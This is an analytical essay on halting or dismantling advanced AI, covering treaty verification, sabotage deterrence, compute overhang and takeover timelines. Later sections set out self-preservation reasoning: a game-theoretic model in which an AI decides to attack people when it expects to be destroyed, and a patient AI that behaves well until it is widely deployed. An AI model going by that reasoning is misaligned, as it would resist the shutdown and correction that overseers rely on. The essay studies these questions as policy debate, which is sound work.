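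Compliance with either proposal would be hard to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. But counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. *Article VII* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, another version of MIRI's text, suggests measuring power, heat and network traffic, or rerunning a declared job elsewhere to see whether the result matches. Plan A's monitoring devices would take another one or two years to develop. None of this equipment helps if a government can build a data centre without the inspectors knowing. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves that problem for politicians to solve.

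The plan's supporters call it "trustless", meaning that neither country could gain by cheating. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that each side would still have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't yet exist. Another reader's critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says that Plan A details how governments would see each other's compute but lacks procedures for deciding what to do about it.

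MIRI's draft does have decision procedures, but one of them undermines its inspections. Every member of an executive council must consent to a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected secret site. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious and might end the agreement, but it would also give a country that was cheating more time.

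Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that some critics of Plan A called its chip tracking a "global panopticon". That seems exaggerated for chip tracking, since very few people own half a million dollars' worth of chips. The complaint is stronger against MIRI's draft, which would also let governments interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse but expect a greater risk from a race that could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

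### How quickly a moratorium could unravel

Both proposals let existing models keep running and leave most chips intact, so a government that abandoned the deal could soon resume training. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them. Rebuilding might then take a country a decade or more. They decided against it, partly to preserve the safe use of existing AI and partly because governments would find it harder to accept.

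Plan A makes this problem worse by allowing a lot of new compute. Under its remedy, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The United States would do the same with its chips in Mongolia.

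This arrangement is ingenious, but each country would have to destroy some of its most valuable property at the moment it most wanted to use it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, concedes that building so much extra compute makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both the verification and the destruction are reliable.

### Sabotage and military force

A state that cannot persuade a rival to stop may try to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat as a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state can expect this, none should make the attempt.

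Nobody has to switch anything off if deterrence works, and an attack after it fails stops one project but leaves the others running. There are no agreed inspections, so each state relies on its own spies to learn what the others are doing. The engineers would probably survive a limited attack, as would any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The project might resume within weeks of a computer failure, but a wrecked data centre would delay it for much longer.

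Critics mostly object to the nuclear comparison. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance may look much like ordinary commercial research until very late. Several American companies openly want to build superintelligence, and it isn't obvious which of their training runs should alarm China enough to attack. Attacking too early could start a war over a project that was never going to succeed, but if China waited too long, the AI might already be helping to defend itself.

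Nuclear deterrence also works by threatening retaliation, which a country can carry out after it is attacked, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. A state can therefore weaken the threat of sabotage by hiding its chips or spreading them out. One reader of a newsletter by Forethought, a research group, suggested that many smaller sites might be safer than a few massive ones if an enemy targets data centres. Spreading chips out would also make them harder to count, so the threat of sabotage could ruin the inspections that a moratorium depends on.

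The last main objection is escalation. A nuclear-armed state might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. If its rivals fear that response, they may never carry out their threat to attack, and the threat won't deter the state if it expects them to hold back. Supporters can answer that sabotage needs only to delay a project long enough for negotiations, and that an unrestrained race is dangerous too.

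Force therefore seems more useful for backing an agreement than for replacing one. Under MIRI's proposal, countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. If an agreement set clear thresholds, governments would at least know what they must not do, which would reduce the danger of an accidental war.

### Why total dismantling is harder still

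A company's executives can withdraw a model from their own servers, but they can't recall one whose weights they have published. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are open-weight models, so anyone may download and keep them. They are no longer among the most capable models, so a dismantling of advanced AI could leave them alone. But dismantling advanced AI gets harder each time a developer publishes the weights of a better model. Plan A recommends against releasing the weights of the most advanced systems, partly because secret projects could build on them. It projects that AI would by default go from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months, though the plan deliberately stretches that step over several years.

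Dismantling chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. If inspectors find 98.5% of the world's chips and governments keep using them, the declared chips outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1. If governments scrap everything they find, the people who hid the other 1.5% have all the remaining compute. A more complete shutdown therefore increases the reward for cheating, unless the hidden chips are too few or too scattered to run anything dangerous.

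Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps only hundreds of them critical to the most advanced work. A government could probably keep track of those people, or pay them to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. If a dismantling left the chip factories standing, a small, competent group that it missed could rebuild advanced AI with enough money.

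That group would also need less compute each year. On past trends, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. The largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate. If 16 H100s is the right limit now, it would be about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single chip would exceed it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once.

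MIRI's draft would slow this decline by banning research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Such a ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Inspectors can look for a data centre's electricity use, but a few people working on a new approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

### Christiano's case for slowing down early

Paul Christiano argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He co-invented a widely used method of training AI with human feedback and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

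Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on earth. If President Trump then tried to stop them, he would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and controlled its servers. Christiano expects hostile AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, any of which could make such an order ineffective.

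He therefore thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. The time needed to prepare for inspections supports his view. If Plan A's monitoring devices take one or two years to develop and the danger could arrive within one, a government that waits for the danger before starting work will be too late. Slowing down would postpone the danger while engineers build the devices.

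Christiano's argument is weakest on when the danger will arrive. He admits that he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases, and that any number is a subjective opinion. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can, and hopes that more careful development would make it much lower. Someone who thinks the danger is ten years away could accept everything he says about shutdowns and still prepare the means to carry one out without first slowing AI development.

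### How the ability to stop may shrink

Even if AI never resists, people may become less able to do without it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They coped with losing it, partly because they had used it for only three days and could go back to older models. Shapira, who uses AI to write software, said he would be fairly happy with an earlier version. A shutdown that also removed the older models would leave people without that substitute. Such a shutdown will become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and governments reorganise their work around AI, and some may not discover how much they depend on a model until it stops.

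Governments can become dependent on AI too. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted to settle its dispute with Anthropic quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If the loss of two models could put that pressure on a government within days, keeping every advanced model switched off for years would be much harder.

More capable AI also requires a more intrusive shutdown. MIRI's draft mainly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that this would no longer be enough once someone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Inspectors would then have to control what every sufficiently powerful chip was doing, even in groups far too small to have trained the model. The same applies to AI that can automate AI research, since it could find ways to train dangerous models with less hardware.

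Other changes could make a shutdown easier. Monitoring devices should improve, and the June dispute has already produced promises of earlier government testing. As long as the best models need giant data centres, their chips will be fairly easy to find. So the ability to stop AI may grow for a few years in countries that prepare, even as the willingness to use it declines.

A government can prepare for a moratorium before deciding whether to impose one. Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, and adding restrictions only as political support grows. A register of large chip clusters would be useful under either Plan A or MIRI's draft, and it would be easiest to compile now, while most of the chips are in places that are hard to hide.

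## What a shutdown would do to the risk of extinction

A shutdown could prevent AI-caused extinction, postpone it, or provoke the attack that people feared. Timing probably matters most. An early shutdown would give researchers years to make AI safe. If people wait for a crisis, they may act too late or too clumsily, and once AI can defeat any attempt to stop it, trying may only make matters worse.

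### Before AI can overpower people

The case for stopping early is that making AI safe takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argues that people must learn how to make each generation of AI safe before they build the next, and that if they run out of time once, they may not get a second chance. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. In his view, anyone who admits that survival might require a long slowdown but still rejects one is in effect planning to die if it does.

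How much the extra time helps depends on who uses it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses in *My AI Opinions* that the risk of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of compute than with a mediocre team in a hurry. Of these three advantages, a halt provides only the time.

Building verification tools and institutions would also take time. Plan A's monitoring devices don't exist yet, and no international body is ready to judge whether a new model is safe enough to approve. Carlsmith expects such a body to be hard to set up, because its members might have to share algorithms and other commercial secrets. Carlsmith would still rather have rules that apply afresh at each level of capability than a single pause after which everyone treats the problem as solved.

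The most complete shutdown isn't necessarily the safest. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a halt is to do alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. Dismantling every such system would leave researchers with nothing to study. People who think this research is hopeless, or that it mostly helps make AI more powerful, would consider that a small loss.

Scott Alexander expects that a halt would mainly delay the danger. He puts the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at about 20%, and gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the danger, that chance would reduce the risk to 12%. He lowers his 20% estimate by only a few points, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, and partly because a pause may just postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries.

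When a forecasting question about extinction has a deadline, delaying extinction past that date counts the same as preventing it. If a moratorium held from 2035 to 2101, AI-caused extinction by 2100 would be very unlikely, even if AI was just as dangerous when development resumed in 2102.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

Development might also be faster after a halt than before it, because chips and ideas can accumulate in the meantime, which AI researchers call an overhang. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, training a model of a given ability takes about a third as many operations each year as the year before. If this continued through a five-year halt and the stock of AI chips doubled every year (a rate assumed for illustration), developers would end the halt with the equivalent of 3⁵ × 2⁵, or nearly 8,000, times as much compute as they had at the start. Their models might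 then improve as much in months as they otherwise would have in years, leaving little chance to notice problems.

A real halt would slow both trends. Researchers could not test new ideas in the largest training runs, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them. Governments could also limit chip production. Ideas are harder to limit than chips. Even if nobody made another chip, the trend in algorithms would multiply effective compute by 243 in five years.

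The overhang is most dangerous if people lift every limit at once. A regime that approved one step at a time could spread the accumulated progress over many years. If the agreement collapsed, nobody would control the pace. A halt that ended this way after producing little safety research could leave people worse off than if they had never stopped.

### Who carries on, and who might fight

A careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, one of which thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. By its estimates, if it stops and the rival carries on, the risk rises by 10 percentage points. If the rival stops too, the risk falls by 40 points. Stopping therefore lowers the overall risk of extinction if the chance that the rival follows is above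 20%.

Scott Alexander thinks that sort of chance is too small to rely on. He wants a global pause lasting decades, but his *Against SURA* (2026) also defends a fallback. The most careful companies would stay ahead, pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, and spend those months using nearly superintelligent AI for alignment research. A company that had already stopped developing AI for good could not take part.

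Geoffrey Irving objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company can pause without stopping for good. It can halt its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. If, in Carlsmith's example, a failed pause of this kind loses the company some of its lead and raises the risk from 50% to 52%, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the rival follows is above about 5%. But a rival that knew the company would resume might wait, so the promise to resume could make the pause less persuasive.

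Enforcing a halt by force could start a war between great powers, which Carlsmith warns could itself threaten humanity's future. An unrestrained race might also lead to war. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

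The risk of war when a shutdown is enforced should be compared with the risk without enforcement, but nobody has a good estimate of either. A forecast of AI-caused extinction could leave out the risk from war entirely. If a nuclear war over data centres killed everyone, a strict judge might not count AI as a proximate cause, and the shutdown would seem to have prevented AI-caused extinction.

Carlsmith worries mainly that international restraint tends to concentrate control over AI among a few actors, and that a badly designed version could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Neither would necessarily cause extinction, but either could make life much worse even if humanity survives.

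### In the middle of a crisis

A disaster could create political will that was missing before. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the firm Gladstone AI, describes one in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. In his scenario, a rogue AI incident leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million, and President Trump then negotiates directly with Xi Jinping. Harris thinks a formal treaty is unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it. An emergency deal would avoid the Senate, but the United States still couldn't confidently verify that China had stopped.

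If people waited for a crisis before stopping AI, they would know more about the danger, be less likely to stop harmless AI, and have enjoyed the benefits of development for longer. But the crisis may not come in time. Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that, while people can still stop AI, an AI disaster or near-disaster will scare them as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did.

A late shutdown would also have to stop a process that was already moving very fast. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects slowing down at that stage to be costly and painful. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance the system would leak or someone would steal it. A late shutdown could then increase the risk by moving the most dangerous AI from a cautious company to an incautious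 one.

Some people worry that if an early pause went by and nothing terrible happened, the public might turn against AI safety and refuse to pause again. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that nobody can stop AI at the moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes time. A successful pause would also make a second one more likely, since people would know it was possible.

### After people lose control

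Scott Alexander defines the point of no return as the moment when people no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, who uses a similar definition, says in *It's still up to us in 2027* that people could reach that point within 12 to 18 months, with AI models that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off.

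On either definition, a shutdown after that point would almost certainly fail, but people may not know when they have passed it. *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* explains that an AI that killed everyone immediately would probably destroy itself too, because nobody would keep the power stations running. A patient AI might behave well until people had deployed it throughout the economy. During that time, people might still be able to cut its power, despite the enormous damage this would do, but they would see no reason to.

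Trying to shut AI down late could also provoke AIs that had no wish to eliminate humanity. Scott Alexander estimates only a 20% chance that, at the current level of safety effort, the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. On that estimate, there is an 80% chance that they would not want to, even though they could defeat us, and an attempt to destroy them might give them a reason.

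### Why each side might strike first

People and AI could therefore end up in a fight that both would have preferred to avoid. An AI with its own goals that expects people to destroy it has a reason to act first, and people who expect this have a reason to destroy it before it acts. Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, model this problem as a game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They assume that AGI will by default pursue goals that people don't want. In the game, each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower or destroy it permanently.

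They conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side ranks the four outcomes as follows. The rankings run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with people's listed first.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks people |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **People attack AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

As in the race between the United States and China, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to attack. Each then gets its second-worst outcome, although both would prefer peace. A promise of peace wouldn't help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

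The ranking may be too gloomy. If war is costly enough, both sides might prefer peace to victory, just as Carlsmith thinks two countries might each prefer to hold back from a race as long as the other did. But fear could still start a war. Suppose an AI values victory at 1, destruction at 0 and peaceful coexistence at *c*. If it waits, people will destroy it with probability *q*. If it attacks, it wins with probability *a*, and people destroy it if it loses. Attacking is the better choice when:

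*a* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

If *c* is 0.6, an AI that sees a 10% chance of being destroyed should attack only if its chance of winning is above 54%. If it sees a 90% chance of being destroyed, it should attack if its chance of winning is above 6%. People who noticed the AI becoming more aggressive would plan more seriously to destroy it, which would raise *q* and lower the threshold again.

In this model, the threat of destruction matters most in the middle of AI's development. An early AI with a 1% chance of winning would not attack, and an AI with a 95% chance would, whether or not they expected people to dismantle them. But an AI with a 30% chance would attack if it expected people to dismantle it and stay peaceful if it expected them to leave it alone. A government trying to prevent a war might therefore cause one at that stage if it announced a plan for total dismantling well before it could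 carry the plan out.

Provoking a weak AI could even be useful, because a failed early attack would warn people of the danger. Scott Alexander points out that most AIs should expect people to replace them before the point of no return, so a hostile one has reason to risk an early attack instead of waiting.

A moratorium on new models is less threatening to existing AIs than dismantling them. A reader who replied to *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* on LessWrong argues that a pause need not make people and AI adversaries, because existing AIs could keep running. The reader adds that current AI doesn't want a hostile superintelligence to take over either.

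### Trade instead of war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose changing the game between humans and AI by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that corporations have, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They think a simpler right against needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. With economic rights, people and AI could make many small trades over a long period. They compare this to trade between countries, which tends to promote peace because it is worth far more than war.

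Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 a year to an AI, and a successful attack would bring it 50 once and end the trade. If the relationship has a probability *r* of surviving each year, then peace is worth:

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … = 10 / (1 − *r*)

When *r* is 90%, peace is worth 100 and the AI has no reason to attack. At 80%, peace and attack are worth the same to the AI, and at 50%, peace is worth only 20. If people announced that they would dismantle all AI next year, *r* would fall to zero and the value of peace to 10. The remedy and a planned dismantling therefore work against each other.

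The proposal works only if trade can serve the AI's goals. A system that wants money to buy computing time might be a good trading partner, but one that wants every resource on earth for a single purpose would value conquest at far more than 50. The AI must also care about the future, and some systems may not have stable goals.

AI must also keep finding people useful. If it could do everything more cheaply than people, the gains from trade would shrink just as its chance of winning a war increased. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that people could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpassed them. It adds that today's AI already lacks the conditions for stable cooperation, because developers can't read an AI's goals, and AI has no reason to believe that people are promoting its welfare and no recourse if they break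 a deal.

The remaining assumption is that people can make promises that AI would believe. A legislature that grants property rights can repeal them. Governments can also dissolve corporations, as Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, so an AI with only a corporation's rights would still have reason to fear destruction. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the compute it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would keep the deal partly because the deal would protect them from one another. That might give them a reason to keep a legal system, but not necessarily one that includes people. If the deal failed, people would already have given up their best means of stopping AI.

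Alexander and Simon argue that American law could require an off-switch even for a future AI that it recognised as a person with a right to go on existing. Governments already restrict people's liberty to protect the public, for instance through quarantine or detention before trial. Suspending an AI and storing its weights and current state would be a similar restriction, but deleting it permanently would be much harder to justify. An AI that trusted people to restart it would have less reason to resist suspension, though that trust may be the hardest part to establish.

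### Whether people could wrong an AI by destroying it

Salib and Goldstein see AI rights as a way to protect people, but others think an AI might deserve protection for its own sake. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Alexander and Simon quote, says corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". If an AI had moral status, meaning its interests mattered in their own right, destroying it could be a serious wrong, and total dismantling could repeat that wrong an enormous number of times. Alexander and Simon don't think today's language models meet the main criteria for personhood.

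Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). If he is right, destroying one wrongs nobody. People who are unsure whether he is right could keep the weights of the systems they switched off, but stored weights would make it easier for someone to bring advanced AI back.

### The cost of never building it

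Even a safe and peaceful halt could be a grave mistake if it meant losing what superintelligence might offer. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI progress, the long-run improvement of chips and the recent surge of investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the market, and would be hard to restart if a pause broke that momentum, so a pause probably means an AI winter. Reversing Yudkowsky and Soares's title, wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

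Some earlier bans support the worry that a shutdown would be permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that nobody knows whether governments will ever lift the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since future people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. Grace seems more likely to be right, because AI has far more eager customers than cloning ever had, though a halt of a decade or two is easier to believe than an endless one.

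wolajacy's argument also sits awkwardly with the fear of an overhang. If investment collapsed, fewer chips would pile up and development would resume slowly. If chips and ideas kept accumulating, there would be no lasting winter. A pause could have some of each problem, but not the worst version of both.

A halt on new models would not remove the benefits of existing ones. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine. This only partly answers the argument about lost benefits, because wolajacy is worried about losing superintelligence, and it doesn't apply if existing models are dismantled too.

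How much harm a temporary halt would do depends on whose interests are counted. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, each year of delay would do great harm to people alive now. Carlsmith summarises work from 2026 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only their interests and concludes that the best delay is at most a few years. This holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls during that time.

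The relevant downside of a shutdown for civilisation as a whole is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year. Scott Alexander gives bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline a 5% chance each of destroying humanity during a 30-year pause. If these risks are independent, the combined chance is about 14%, or 0.5% a year.

These figures lead to very different halts. Suppose superintelligence would now carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that safety research during a halt halves this risk every *h* years. Let *b* be the yearly cost of waiting. The best length, *t*, is the one that gives the highest chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence:

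exp(−*bt*) × (1 − 0.2 × 2^(−*t*/*h*))

| Whose future counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best halt if research halves the risk every 5 years | Best halt if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.75% | 10 years | 3 years |
| Civilisation, with Scott Alexander's risks | 0.5% | 12 years | 13 years |
| Civilisation, with Carlsmith's risk | 0.1% | 24 years | 57 years |

If research is slow, the best halt is shorter for someone who counts only people alive now, because each year of waiting reduces their risk too little to justify the delay. With Carlsmith's low background risk, slow research makes the best halt longer for someone who cares about the whole future, because waiting adds little risk and the danger takes longer to remove. The calculation optimistically assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate the other risks entirely. It also ignores any wish to settle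 other matters first. Häggström, for example, would want democratic consent before going ahead, even if researchers had solved alignment.

Carlsmith puts much weight on future generations and expects a wise, well-coordinated world to delay superintelligence by at least several years. But the same reasoning counts against keeping a halt in place until someone could prove that AI was safe, as some campaigners want. Once the risk from AI was tiny, each further year of delay might add more danger from other sources than it removed.

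If a halt might never end, the choice between halting and building now depends on how good a future without superintelligence would be. Suppose a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100% and extinction is worth zero. Building it now, at a 20% risk of extinction, is then worth 80% on average. Suppose also that a halt would cut the risk to 5%, ignoring other dangers, but might become permanent. For someone who thinks a future without superintelligence would be worth only 10%, perhaps because far fewer people would ever live, the halt is better only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 18%. If that future is worth 50%, the limit is 33%. Someone who values it at 90% should prefer the halt even if it is certain to last forever.
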